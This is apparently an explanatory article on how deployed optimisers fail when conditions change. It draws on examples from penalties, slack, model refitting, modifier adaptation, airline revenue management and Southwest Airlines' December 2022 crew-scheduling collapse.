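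If a breakdown takes away 20 machine hours, the workshop still earns 3,000 with the spare hours. Without them, it has only 80 machine hours left and can earn at most 2,600. The spare hours are therefore worth 400 on a day with a breakdown and nothing on other days. If breakdowns happen one day in a hundred, the spare hours are worth 4 a day on average, and giving them up to save 10 is sensible. If the machines age and break down one day in ten, the spare hours are worth 40 a day on average. The objective still assigns them a value of zero, which was nearly right when breakdowns were rare but is now badly wrong.

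*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) assumes that everything people value competes for limited resources and that the objective counts only some of it. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted quantity is then at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimiser could get a higher score by reducing an omitted quantity and using the freed resources to increase something the objective counts, so it would not have finished.

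Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a quantity left out of the objective may fall to its minimum without harm. This depends on what they call its sensitivity, roughly how much people gain from it per unit of resources spent on it. Sensitivity typically rises as a quantity becomes scarce, so a quantity that designers were right to leave out can later need to be included. The paper shows that people can keep improving the outcome by repeatedly choosing which quantities to count, but only if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

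### What happens when everybody removes slack

Losing slack can do more damage across a network of companies than in one workshop. Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, simulated an economy in which companies depend on each other for perishable inputs that have no substitutes. Each company's productivity fluctuates at random, and each keeps some stock as a precaution. The economy remains stable while stocks are above a critical level, but below that level a large economy almost certainly collapses eventually, even though each shock hits only one company. Total output also becomes much more volatile as stocks fall towards the critical level.

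Companies may therefore save money by holding less stock for a long time before they see the danger. Martin and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies towards the critical level, but their simulation does not test this because it includes neither storage costs nor competition. They also found that the fragile region disappears when companies have enough alternative suppliers and can switch quickly. Earlier models of trains and flights show a similar threshold for spare time in a schedule.

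Some evidence suggests that slack has this insurance value. Martin and colleagues cite research on French companies during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which those with low stocks or few alternative suppliers lost substantially more output. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), an overview of the field, describes how carmakers ran short of semiconductors from 2020 onwards. They had designed lean supply chains, usually with only one or a few suppliers for each part. Neither case shows that software removed the slack, since managers had pursued lean production for decades. TechTarget claims that machine learning removes slack when cost reduction dominates, and that the harm appears later as burnout and disengagement, but its article gives no data.

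Efficiency and resilience can require different things. *Lack of Resilience in Transportation Networks* (2019) points out that a road network can be efficient because its roads have enough capacity, while its resilience can come from alternative routes, which may be slow. Minimising travel time on an ordinary day gives no reason to maintain a slow back road. Some of the benefit of resilience may also go to other people. In the theoretical model of *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025), specialised inputs raise output in normal times but slow recovery when a supplier fails, and individual producers ignore the losses that their specialisation causes further down the chain. A company could correctly value what slack is worth to itself and still keep too little for the chain as a whole.

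### A proxy that stops tracking the result

Some objectives contain a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the result people want. Machine utilisation, the share of available time that a machine is running, is a common proxy. Suppose a factory can make 80 units a day and customers want 100. Every extra hour of running produces units the factory can sell, so utilisation is a good proxy for sales. If demand falls to 50, an optimiser that maximises utilisation will still report 100% and make 80 units a day, 30 of which will go unsold and pile up in the warehouse.

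A price can similarly stop producing the intended result. Besides its reserve penalty, PJM has a penalty of $2,000 per megawatt-hour for congestion on power lines. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit explained in *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. FERC* (2023) that this is the most PJM's dispatch algorithm will spend to relieve an overloaded line. If no cheaper remedy is enough, the penalty sets the price of congestion. This high price is meant to attract investment that removes the bottleneck.

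In January 2022, PJM closed one of the three lines to Virginia's Northern Neck peninsula for an upgrade that would take about two years. The other two became congested, and the penalty frequently set the price. PJM argued that the price could no longer serve its purpose, because new power plants would not be ready before the line returned to service and local demand for electricity hardly responded to price. FERC suspended the penalty there in February 2022, and a divided court upheld the decision the following year.

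Danly (2022), in *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, criticised FERC's decision for calling the congestion unresolvable and dismissing a plan to fit new cables to a line as too speculative. The work went ahead, and the area had no congestion from 15 March, within four weeks of the order. This shows how hard it can be to tell when a penalty has lost its purpose, though it doesn't show that the high price prompted the work.

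### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law also concerns measures that stop working. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote Charles Goodhart's original claim that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. They distinguish four mechanisms. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise it. Extreme scores may occur only in conditions where the old relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. An intervention may break the causal link between the measure and the goal. Other people may manipulate the measure for their own ends.

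In all of these cases, somebody's efforts to raise the measure cause the failure. With objective drift, the optimiser can do exactly what it did before while the world changes around it. The notation in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) makes the difference clear. It writes the goal as $G = M + \xi$, where $M$ is the proxy and $\xi$ the discrepancy, and asks what happens to $G$ as optimisation pushes $M$ higher and higher. For objective drift, the discrepancy needs a date:

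$$G_t = M + \xi_t .$$

When the warehouse delays an order, $M$ is always −5. The discrepancy is 0 in normal times and −55 during the shortage, although nobody has changed $M$.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a pattern in which optimising a proxy improves behaviour up to some threshold and then makes it worse, so stopping in time would preserve the gains. During the shortage there are no early gains, because every delayed order loses 40, including the first. Delaying fewer orders reduces the total loss, but correcting the decisions requires a new penalty.

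The two problems can occur together. When an optimiser gives up the workshop's spare machine hours to cut costs, it removes the reserve itself, as in Goodhart's law. The loss becomes serious only when the machines start to break down more often, which is a change from outside.

### Are these really errors in the model or the constraints?

One could object that "objective drift" is an unnecessary category, because a complete model with the right constraints would solve all of these problems. The history of the shortage penalty supports this view. Liberopoulos and colleagues credit Schwartz (1966) with recognising that lost goodwill should appear as a change in future demand rather than as a direct penalty. If the warehouse's model predicted how many customers leave after a late delivery, the optimiser could maximise long-run profit. If that prediction became outdated, the problem would be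 an ordinary stale model.

Constraints can replace penalties too. The workshop could require 20 machine hours to stay free, and the warehouse could forbid late orders. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an optimiser holds every quantity left out of its objective at its present level, any improvement in its score is a real improvement. They admit that this is difficult in practice, because those quantities are probably numerous and unknown. Constraints also go out of date. If the express price rises to 100 while a delay costs 60, a ban on late orders wastes 40 per order, as much as the old penalty did.

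The objection is largely right mathematically, and the same mistake can often appear as a weight, a constraint or a missing equation. The distinction still affects the remedy because it determines what evidence could correct the error. If the warehouse records which customers come back after a late delivery, it can estimate the cost of delay and update that estimate like any other part of the model. But these data arrive slowly, and delays will look harmless in records from normal times, so a manager may learn more in a day by phoning a few customers.

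Other judgements have no correct value that data could reveal, such as how much overtime a company should ask of tired staff to keep its delivery dates. Someone with the authority to make that choice has to make it, and that person is often not the engineer who retrains the model. A company that mistakes the warehouse's losses for a forecasting problem may buy a better forecast, but its optimiser will still delay the same 1,000 orders.

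## Why does refitting the model to new data not always help?

Refitting an outdated model means adjusting its parameters until its predictions match recent measurements. This works when the model's equations can describe the plant's current behaviour and the new data contain enough information to determine each parameter. Otherwise, the refitted model may match every measurement and still lead to the same bad decision. Refitting can also make decisions worse, because an optimiser's choices affect which data it collects.

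### Refit, then reoptimise

In chemical plants, RTO commonly repeats a cycle called the two-step scheme. The software waits for the plant to reach a steady state, then adjusts the model's parameters to fit the latest measurements. It calculates the most profitable setpoints for the refitted model and sends them to the plant's controllers. The cycle restarts once the plant has settled again. The waiting makes the scheme slow, and *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* adds that the methods for detecting a steady state need careful tuning. Newer versions avoid the wait by using measurements taken before the plant has settled.

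Refitting the model and then re-optimising is intuitive and popular, according to del Rio Chanona and colleagues, but it can keep a plant from reaching its best operating point because the two steps are poorly integrated. Refitting finds the parameters that minimise prediction errors, while optimisation depends on the direction in which profit rises. A model can predict today's profit perfectly and still get that direction wrong.

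Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor (1994) therefore proposed a different test for models used in RTO. A model is adequate if at least one choice of its parameters makes its optimum coincide with that of the real process. In their review of the field, *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016) call the adequacy conditions difficult both to achieve and to verify. One reason is that nobody knows the plant's true optimum in advance.

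### A perfect fit at the wrong setting

Suppose a plant's profit at setting $u$ used to be $-(u-1)^2$, measured relative to the best it could earn. The engineers built a model with the same shape,

$$-(u-1)^2 + a,$$

and the software can refit only $a$. Conditions then change, and the plant's profit becomes $-(u-3)^2$. The best setting is now 3, but the plant is still running at 1.

At that setting the plant earns −4 and the model predicts $a$, so the software sets $a$ to −4 to make them match exactly. It then maximises $-(u-1)^2 - 4$, which still peaks at $u = 1$. The next measurement is −4 again, so the software makes no correction, and the plant continues to lose 4 in every period while its engineers see a prediction error of zero.

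Changing the plant's setting by hand helps only briefly. If an operator sets it to 4, where the plant loses only 1, the software changes $a$ to 8 to match the new measurement and then returns the setting to 1. Changing $a$ raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak. The model was adequate before operating conditions changed because its peak was in the right place, but no value of $a$ can now put the peak at 3.

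Refitting can also move a plant away from a good setting. For example, the software might model hourly profit at setting $u$ as $100 - (u-b)^2$ and adjust only $b$, the position of the peak. The plant is running at its best setting, 3, when a leak starts to cost 4 an hour at every setting, so its profit becomes $96 - (u-3)^2$. The model has no term for leaks, so it can predict 96 only if $b$ moves to 1 or 5. When the plant moves to that new setting, its profit drops to 92, whereas without refitting it would have stayed at 96. The software can never settle at 3, because refitting to a measurement taken there moves the model's peak away again.

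*Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (Mandur and Budman, 2015) describes in general terms how refitting can fail when a model's structure is wrong. The parameters change from one operating point to the next to make up for what the model leaves out. The refitted model may then be accurate near the latest data but wrong about how profit responds to the settings. In the worst case, the predicted slope of profit has the opposite sign to the real one, so the optimiser moves the plant in the wrong direction.

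### Correcting the slope instead of the parameters

Modifier adaptation corrects the optimisation problem instead of refitting the model's parameters. *On the equivalence between the modifier-adaptation and trust-region frameworks* (2013) traces the method to work by Roberts in 1978 and describes its philosophy as making local corrections to an inherently incorrect model.

Let $\Phi(u)$ be the profit according to the model and $\Phi_p(u)$ the plant's actual profit. If the plant is now at $u_k$, the software optimises a corrected profit:

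$$\Phi_k(u) = \Phi(u) + \varepsilon_k + \lambda_k (u - u_k).$$

The value correction is $\varepsilon_k = \Phi_p(u_k) - \Phi(u_k)$, the gap between actual and predicted profit. The gradient correction is $\lambda_k = \Phi_p'(u_k) - \Phi'(u_k)$, the gap between the two slopes. With both corrections, the model has the same height and slope as the plant at the current setting. Each round has four steps:

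1. Let the plant settle at $u_k$ and measure its profit.
2. Estimate how the profit changes when $u$ changes slightly.
3. Calculate $\varepsilon_k$ and $\lambda_k$.
4. Find the peak of the corrected profit, move the plant there or part of the way, and start again.

In the first example, with $a = 0$, the plant earns −4 at $u = 1$ and the model predicts 0, so $\varepsilon = -4$. The plant's slope is $-2(1-3) = 4$ and the model's is 0, so $\lambda = 4$. The corrected profit is

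$$-(u-1)^2 - 4 + 4(u-1) = -(u-3)^2 .$$

Its peak is at 3, so the plant reaches its best setting in one step.

The method is this fast only because the two curves have the same curvature. If the model's curve were twice as sharp, the plant would move from 1 to 2, then to 2.5 and 2.75, halving its distance from the optimum each time. If it were half as sharp, the plant would jump from 1 to 5 and back to 1 indefinitely. Marchetti and colleagues explain that engineers usually filter the corrections or the moves to prevent such overshooting. In this example, moving only half the recommended distance would take the plant straight from 1 to 3.

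Modifier adaptation has its own adequacy condition: the model must curve the right way at the plant's optimum. If the model has a valley where the plant has a peak, correcting the slope will not produce a peak. Marchetti and colleagues consider this condition much easier to meet than those of the two-step scheme, because engineers can replace the model with a simpler one that always curves the right way.

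The value correction did not affect the decision in this example, since it only shifts the curve up or down, but it does matter for constraints. Suppose the pressure in a vessel must stay below 60, and the model predicts a pressure of $10u$ when it is really $12u$. The model allows settings up to $u = 6$, where the pressure is actually 72. After the software adds the missing 12 to the prediction, the highest permitted setting is 4.8, and further rounds bring it to the correct value of 5. Correcting the slope as well would give 5 at once. In both cases the plant exceeds its limit in the first round, because the method guarantees safe settings only once it has converged.

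*Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) points out that modifier adaptation also does not produce a better description of the plant. This may be a problem where people need accurate predictions for other reasons. For example, operators of some biological processes have to know how toxic by-products will build up during a batch, as Mandur and Budman note. Mandur and Budman's method changes the parameters to get the slopes right, then corrects the model's outputs so that the predictions still fit.

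### The price of measuring a slope

No instrument measures how a plant's profit would respond to a different setting, so the usual way to find out is to change one setting slightly, wait for the plant to settle, and compare the profit before and after. In the example, moving the setting from 1 to 1.1 raises the profit from −4 to −3.61, which gives a slope of 3.9, close to the true value of 4.

The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes between the two measurements. Suppose a poorer batch of raw material arrives after the first and lowers the profit by 0.5. The second reading is then −4.11 and the estimated slope is −1.1, so the software moves the plant to 0.45, further from its best setting. A larger test step makes the estimate less sensitive to such errors. Moving from 1 to 2 would give a slope of 2.5 despite the poorer material, and the next setting would be 2.25. However, a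 large step in the wrong direction costs more and may break a constraint.

Testing also takes time, which matters most when conditions change often. Patrón and Ricardez-Sandoval, in *Directional modifier adaptation based on input selection for real-time optimization*, give a condition for the method to converge before the next disturbance:

$$n\,(m\tau + T) \le \Delta T .$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds the method needs, $m$ the number of inputs to test, $\tau$ the duration of one test, $T$ the time the plant takes to settle at its new setting, and $\Delta T$ the time between disturbances. For a plant with six inputs, two-hour tests, a settling time of four hours and a method that needs four rounds, conditions must stay the same for 64 hours.

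Testing fewer inputs saves time. Patrón and Ricardez-Sandoval simulated a reactor with two inputs, the flow of one feed and the temperature, and changed the flow of the other feed at regular intervals. Each test took two and a half hours. They compared standard modifier adaptation, which tests both inputs in every round, with a version that corrects the slope only for the input with the larger economic effect.

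| Time between changes | Total profit, both inputs | Total profit, one input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 hours | $46,555 | $72,673 | +56% |
| 10 hours | $63,667 | $92,379 | +45% |
| 12.5 hours | $106,784 | $129,272 | +21% |
| 15 hours | $150,076 | $115,675 | −23% |

Each total covers 40 changes, so the runs differ in length and only the figures within a row are comparable. When the feed changed every 7.5 hours, testing both inputs took five of those hours and left little time to benefit from the result. When it changed every 15 hours, the full method had enough time, and the shortcut earned less because it generally does not reach the true optimum. The interval at which one method overtakes the other will differ between plants. The simulation also assumed that the software could easily detect each disturbance, which is harder in practice.

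Other variants estimate slopes from earlier operating points or from measurements taken before the plant has settled. Del Rio Chanona and colleagues use Gaussian process regression to learn the gap between model and plant from past measurements. This statistical method estimates an unknown function and its uncertainty. Reusing old data reduces the number of tests needed, but if the plant has just changed, the old measurements may describe a gap that no longer exists.

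### Good predictions and false optima

The models so far had only one or two adjustable numbers. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Prithvi Dake, Rahul Bindlish and James Rawlings, 2026) tested whether a flexible model with plenty of data avoids these problems, using a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate from ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid. The optimiser could choose three feed rates, the reactor temperature and the share of gas to recycle. The researchers knew the plant's true optimum, and a search from many starting points found no other.

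They trained two types of model. The hybrid models contained the known mass balances and thermodynamics, and used neural networks only for the reaction rates. The black-box models used a neural network for the reactor's entire behaviour. The training data came from 200 random combinations of settings and covered the whole range the optimiser could choose from, so the models never had to extrapolate. For each version of each model, the researchers trained 20 copies that differed only in their random starting values or, in one version, in the parameters they started from.

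The models were good by the usual standards. On data held back from training, the hybrid models' average error was at most about 2% of the mean concentration, and the black-box models' was about 5%. The 20 copies of each version made almost the same predictions, which engineers would normally take as a sign of reliability.

The researchers then optimised each model and calculated what the simulated plant would earn at the recommended settings. Most of the models had several optima, although the plant had only one, and their recommendations depended on where the search started. In the worst case, a hybrid model lost just over 30% of the best possible profit and a black-box model lost more than 50%. Profit at the optimum was only 7.4% of revenue, so losing half of it equals about 4% of revenue.

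Only one of the six versions, a hybrid model trained on direct measurements of the reaction rates, reliably found the true optimum. Real plants do not usually have these measurements, but the model's success shows that the networks were flexible enough and that the experiments covered the right conditions. The researchers then used its parameters as the starting point for training on concentrations, the data a plant would actually have. This training moved the model away from the correct optimum, and the resulting loss was only occasionally near zero. Smaller training steps reduced this movement, but only by keeping the model close to the answer the researchers had supplied.

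A model can predict profit closely and still have large errors in its slope. Suppose the true profit is $-(u-3)^2$ and a model adds a slight ripple, $0.1\sin(20u)$. The model's predictions are never off by more than 0.1, but the ripple changes the slope by up to 2, enough to give the curve seven peaks instead of one. A search that climbs from the left stops at the first peak, near $u = 2.03$, where the true profit is 0.94 below its maximum. That loss is more than nine times the largest prediction error. The trained models had more complicated errors, but they also had false peaks. At one of these, the model's surface was close to a saddle, rising in some directions and falling in others. Modifier adaptation would also fail there, because the model has the wrong curvature.

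The study shows that a model can fit the data well and still lead to bad decisions, but it does not test drift, because the plant stayed the same throughout. The researchers expect disturbances and less informative data to make the problem worse, which seems plausible, but they simulated neither. The largest losses are the worst results among many training runs and starting points. Even so, a low prediction error after a refit is weak evidence that the next decision will be good. The researchers propose that anyone selling such a model should first show that it can find the known optimum of a simulated plant.

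### When the optimiser limits its own data

Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings could vary the settings as widely as they liked, but a working optimiser mostly collects data at the settings it has already chosen. In the first example, suppose the engineers let the software refit the position of the peak as well as its height, using the model $-(u-b)^2 + a$. This model is adequate, since $b = 3$ and $a = 0$ describe the plant exactly. But as long as the plant stays at $u = 1$, every measurement is −4, which also fits $b = 1$ and $a = -4$. More measurements at that setting would not distinguish the two fits. One accurate measurement at $u = 2$, where the plant earns −1, would be enough to determine both $b$ and $a$.

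According to Mandur and Budman, the two-step scheme also needs its settings to vary enough to update all the parameters. Some methods therefore choose settings partly for the information they provide, even though this lowers profit in the meantime. The cooling system in the first section, whose old controller had rarely varied the settings, also chose them this way.

A shop's stock can limit its sales data. If 120 customers want a product and the shop has 100 units, it records 100 sales. Statisticians call such a record censored, because it shows only that demand was at least 100. Suppose weekly demand is 80, 100 or 120 with equal probability, the shop starts each week with 100 units, and unsold units do not carry over. Average sales are (80 + 100 + 100) / 3, or about 93, although average demand is 100.

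If the shop treats sales as demand and uses the average as its next stock level, it will stock 93 units. Average sales then fall to 89, so it stocks 89, and the level continues to fall towards 80. At 80 units, the shop sells out every week, so its sales no longer vary and its sales forecast is always right, but it turns away an average of 20 customers a week.

The same records would not show an increase in demand. If demand doubled, the shop would still sell 80 units a week, and refitting the forecast would change nothing. A fall in demand below 80 would show up immediately. The shop can avoid the decline by stocking more than it forecasts. With 20% more stock than average sales, the stock level in this example would rise from 100 to 120, which covers the highest demand. The shop could also record when it sells out and treat sales in those weeks as a minimum estimate of demand.

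### The spiral-down effect

Airlines can fall into a similar pattern even if they record every sale correctly. An airline often sells the same seats at a low and a high fare, and holds back a number of them, called the protection level, for people who will pay more. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses what happens when an airline sets this level from past high-fare sales and overlooks that some of those customers will buy a cheap ticket if they can.

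Cooper and colleagues describe a spiral-down effect in airline ticket sales. When cheap tickets are available, fewer high-fare tickets sell, so the airline's estimate of high-fare demand falls. It then reserves fewer seats for high-fare customers on the next flight, which makes more cheap tickets available and lowers high-fare sales again.

Suppose an airline sells 200 seats on a flight at fares of 100 and 400. Eighty leisure travellers book first and will pay only the low fare. After them, leisure and business travellers book alternately. All 80 business travellers would pay 400, but they buy a cheap ticket if one is left. The airline correctly estimates that 80 people would pay the high fare and reserves 80 seats for it. For each later flight, it reserves as many seats for the high fare as it sold at that fare on the previous flight.

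| Flight | Seats protected | Low-fare tickets sold | Low-fare tickets bought by business travellers | High-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 120 | 20 | 60 | 36,000 |
| Second | 60 | 140 | 30 | 50 | 34,000 |
| Third | 50 | 150 | 35 | 45 | 33,000 |
| Eventually | 40 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 32,000 |

The same 80 business travellers would pay the high fare on every flight, but to the airline it looks as if half of them have disappeared. The best choice is to protect 120 seats, which leaves just enough cheap tickets for the early leisure travellers. The airline would then earn 40,000, even with 40 seats empty.

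How far the protection level falls depends on who books late. In this example it stops at 40 seats. If all the late bookers were business travellers, it would fall from 80 to 40 and then to zero, and the airline would sell every ticket at the low fare.

This model was wrong from the start, not stale, but refitting turned its error into a growing loss. Without updates, the airline would have kept protecting 80 seats and earning 36,000. More frequent updates would make its revenue fall sooner. A better forecast would estimate how many people would pay the high fare if the low fare were closed, and the airline can learn this only from flights on which it closes the low fare at different times.

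Performative prediction is the machine-learning term for the general case, in which decisions based on a prediction change the outcome it predicts. Each refit finds the parameters that best fit the data produced while people acted on the previous version of the model. Repeated refitting may settle on a model that best fits the data it helps to produce, even though another model would lead to better results. The airline reaches such a point when it predicts 40 high-fare sales, protects 40 seats and sells exactly 40. Every later refit gives the same forecast, and the airline keeps earning 8,000 less per flight than it could.

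## What has happened when conditions outran deployed optimisers?

Southwest Airlines lost control of its schedule over Christmas 2022. The airline, its pilots' union and the federal regulator, which had different interests, all later gave public accounts of what happened. Companies rarely leave this much public evidence when an optimiser fails. There is less for Delta Air Lines, Zillow, Instacart and an unnamed drinks maker, and the drinks maker's case rests on one person's story.

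### A storm at Southwest's two largest stations

Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports that Southwest cancelled 16,700 flights between 21 and 31 December. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports 16,900 cancellations and more than two million stranded passengers.

Southwest's trouble began when a winter storm hit Denver and Chicago Midway at the same time. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, told the Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that a quarter of its pilots and flight attendants start and finish their work at those two airports, and that they generally work in three-day blocks that take them all over the network. When a crew could not leave Denver on the first day, its flights on the second and third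 days also had no crew, even in cities with clear skies.

Southwest had prepared by cancelling some flights in advance, as it usually does, but the cold and wind were worse than forecast. The airline had to cancel almost all its flights at Denver from the evening of 21 December to the morning of 23 December, and at Midway from midday on 22 December to the end of 23 December. Many were what the industry calls close-in cancellations, made shortly before departure, when crews were already on their way or at the gate.

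### Separate tools for aircraft and crews

Southwest used one program to repair its aircraft schedule and another to repair its crew schedule. *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Murray, 2023), testimony to the same hearing from the president of the pilots' union, describes both. "Baker", which Southwest wrote itself and named after a late executive, reroutes aircraft and passengers after delays and cancellations. SkySolver, a General Electric product, reassigns crews.

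Baker takes little account of where the crews are. SkySolver works out separate solutions for pilots and flight attendants, and Murray said these can contradict Baker's plan, especially during a disruption. Baker could therefore give an aircraft a sensible route that no available crew could fly.

The arrangement worked as long as most crews were where the schedule placed them. Southwest executives told The Wall Street Journal (*How Southwest Airlines Melted Down*, 2022) that SkySolver had helped the airline through recent hurricanes and snowstorms. Over Thanksgiving, a month before the collapse, the airline cancelled only about 70 of 26,000 flights.

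On 22 December, late cancellations began to invalidate finished plans. According to Murray, schedulers had already planned the next day, allowing for delays, legal limits on working hours and rest periods. When the new cancellations came in, they had to start from scratch. The Wall Street Journal describes this happening several times over the following days. Executives would think they had the problem under control, then have to cancel more flights, which undid the new crew plans.

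This resembles the earlier calculation of how long a plan takes when every change forces a restart, except that Southwest caused some of the changes itself. Planes without crews were occupying gates that arriving planes needed, so the airline cancelled more flights to keep its airports from becoming gridlocked. Each round of cancellations left more crews in the wrong place.

### How the crew records fell behind

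Watterson told the senators that the crew software "didn't stop working". The schedulers could not keep up with the number of changes, so they did not update individual crew assignments in time. Without current assignments, the software could not find crews for the flights that needed them.

He had been more specific on a call with investors two weeks earlier, Travel Weekly reported, saying that SkySolver was good at changing future schedules but could not record changes after the fact. Once it was behind, it could not catch up. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, told the news site Axios, in an interview Murray quotes, that the software was having to solve problems that were "already in the past".

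The crew records were stale state data, so even with a perfect model and the right objective, the software could have assigned a pilot stuck in Denver to a flight in Baltimore.

Records can fall this far behind even if the staff are only slightly too slow. In an invented example, schedulers can enter 500 crew changes an hour, but a storm produces 600. If they deal with the changes in order, one that arrives $t$ hours into the storm has to wait

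$$W = \frac{(600-500)\,t}{500} = 0.2\,t$$

hours. After five hours the wait is one hour, which may cause few problems. After 15 hours it is three hours, so any change to a flight that leaves within three hours enters the system too late to be of use. After 20 hours the wait is four hours and the backlog has reached 2,000 changes.

A faster solver would not shorten this queue, because the delay comes before the solver starts. If changes fall in proportion to flights, cancelling a tenth of the flights still leaves 540 changes an hour, and the backlog keeps growing. Cancelling two thirds leaves 200 an hour, and the schedulers can clear the backlog of 2,000 in less than seven hours.

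The backlog also made itself worse. Murray testified that the scheduling systems had assigned some crew members wrongly and lost track of others, so schedulers had to trace people by phone. Crews without instructions or hotel rooms were calling the same lines. The Wall Street Journal saw screenshots showing hold times of eight hours or more. Pilots who could not get through could not receive new assignments or tell the airline where they were.

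### Pencil, paper and empty planes

By Christmas, schedulers were matching crews to aircraft by hand. Watterson told staff in a message on 26 December that the airline had aircraft available but its technology could not match crews to them. Murray's summary of the message mentions pencil and paper. The scheduling department could not do nearly enough of the work manually, and on 24 or 25 December it told dispatchers it could take no more inquiries.

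Meanwhile, many pilots were deadheading, which means riding as passengers to reach their next assignment. Murray reports that between 1,000 and more than 2,500 Southwest pilots did this each day. One spent five days at work only deadheading and ended up in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from his base. The union also estimates that more than 1,000 pilots had working days longer than 15 hours, which led more of them to report that they were too tired to fly.

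To get aircraft and crews back into position, Southwest operated 517 flights with no passengers, many of them on routes where it had cancelled the ordinary flight and left customers stranded.

For several days the executives kept the airline flying, as they normally did in a disruption. Jordan told The Wall Street Journal that things were typically in decent shape by the third or fourth day. On the afternoon of 25 December, Watterson still thought the worst might be over. The next day the executives gave up on repairing the schedule piece by piece. They cancelled about two thirds of flights for 27 to 29 December and used the time to move people and planes where they were needed. The airline returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems.

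The big cut probably worked because it reduced the number of new changes, as in the invented example, and let schedulers handle the cancellations before the flights were due. The union was more critical. According to Murray, Southwest cancelled every flight it considered to be without a crew, which broke the connections of crews who would have used those aircraft later and created more deadheading. Both views can be right, since a clumsy cut can still be better than carrying on.

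### What the collapse cost

Southwest's estimates of the cost rose as more of its effects became clear. The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023) reported a company estimate of about $825 million in early January, roughly half of it lost revenue. Later that month, Travel Weekly put the cost at $800 million, with another $300 million to $350 million expected in the first quarter of 2023, partly because customers were reluctant to book. Together, these figures are consistent with the total of more than $1.1 billion in Transport Topics' *Southwest Reaches $140 Million Settlement for 2022 Meltdown*.

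Some of this cost came from the storm itself rather than from out-of-date crew records, since a storm of that size would have been expensive even for an airline with perfect information. The timing of the cancellations gives a rough idea of the split. More than 13,000 of the 16,700 came between 24 and 29 December, after the storm had ended, according to Travel Weekly. If every cancellation cost the same, those later ones would account for more than $600 million of the first $800 million.

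That figure probably overestimates what current records would have saved. Watterson testified that the storm was still causing trouble further east after it left Denver and Chicago. Crews who had missed two days of work would also have needed time to get back into position under any system. Still, in the hearing transcript, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023), Senator Maria Cantwell observed that many airlines had recovered quickly from the same weather. A large part of the later disruption was therefore probably avoidable.

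### Whose account holds up?

Southwest and the pilots' union agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. According to Murray, a vice president sent a memo during the storm that blamed sick calls, tiredness and too few volunteers for overtime. By the investor call a month later, executives were repeatedly saying that they had had enough staff and aircraft, and the union agreed. Both sides also say that late changes overwhelmed the crew-scheduling system, which could not catch up. These shared points are the most reliable part of the story because the two sides had opposite reasons for describing the events.

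Accounts of the cause differ. Jordan told Axios that the collapse began with the weather and "wasn't a technology event". The weather did come first, but he plays down what his own managers said at the time. In a message on 26 December, Watterson blamed the technology for the failure to match crews and planes. A day later, in a message that The Air Current quotes, the head of crew scheduling, Brendan Conlon, told employees that the airline had long known about the limits of its tools.

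The union blames years of underinvestment, and it has some evidence. In October 2021, storms in Florida led to a similar breakdown in crew scheduling, with more than 2,200 cancellations and a cost of $75 million. On 7 November 2022, Murray said on a podcast that the airline was one thunderstorm away from a complete meltdown. But his prediction is weaker evidence because the union had been warning about the technology since 2014, and a warning repeated for eight years has a good chance of eventually being right.

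Murray also had reasons to make management look bad. His union negotiates pilots' contracts, and his testimony criticises dividends, share buybacks and executive stock options alongside the software. He said that nearly all the cancelled flights had an assigned captain and first officer when the airline cancelled them. But by his own account, the crew records were often wrong by then, so a flight with two pilots listed may have had neither of them in the right city.

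The regulator's findings provide little information about the optimisers. The Department of Transportation's $140 million penalty was for poor customer service (slow refunds, missing notifications and unanswered phone lines), so its size is not evidence about what went wrong in crew scheduling. The department separately investigated whether Southwest had published an unrealistic schedule, but closed that investigation without reaching a finding. According to the aviation news service ch-aviation, Southwest accepted the settlement without agreeing with the department's conclusions.

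### Why did the same tool work elsewhere?

Other U.S. airlines also used SkySolver, as Southwest's executives told investors. Murray testified that those airlines had used it during the same storm without issue. If he is right, the software alone cannot explain the collapse.

Murray blamed Southwest's use of the tool alongside outdated procedures and several poorly connected systems. The shape of the network may have contributed too. Many rivals route their planes through a central hub, but Southwest's generally fly from city to city. Samuel Engel, an aviation consultant, told The Wall Street Journal that this makes problems harder to contain. Murray rejected that explanation and defended the network as a competitive advantage when managed well.

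The comparison with other airlines does not rule out a fault in the software either. SkySolver could not record changes after the fact, and a customer would discover this only when its schedulers fell far enough behind. Another airline might have used the same product for years without falling that far behind. Nobody has published how many late changes each airline put through the tool that week, so it is unclear whether the others handled the same load better or had a smaller one.

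Southwest's case combined new and old problems. The crew records became stale in December, but the software had presumably lacked the missing function from the start, and Baker's failure to account for crews was also an old weakness. These two older problems did little damage in ordinary storms.

### Did the repairs work?

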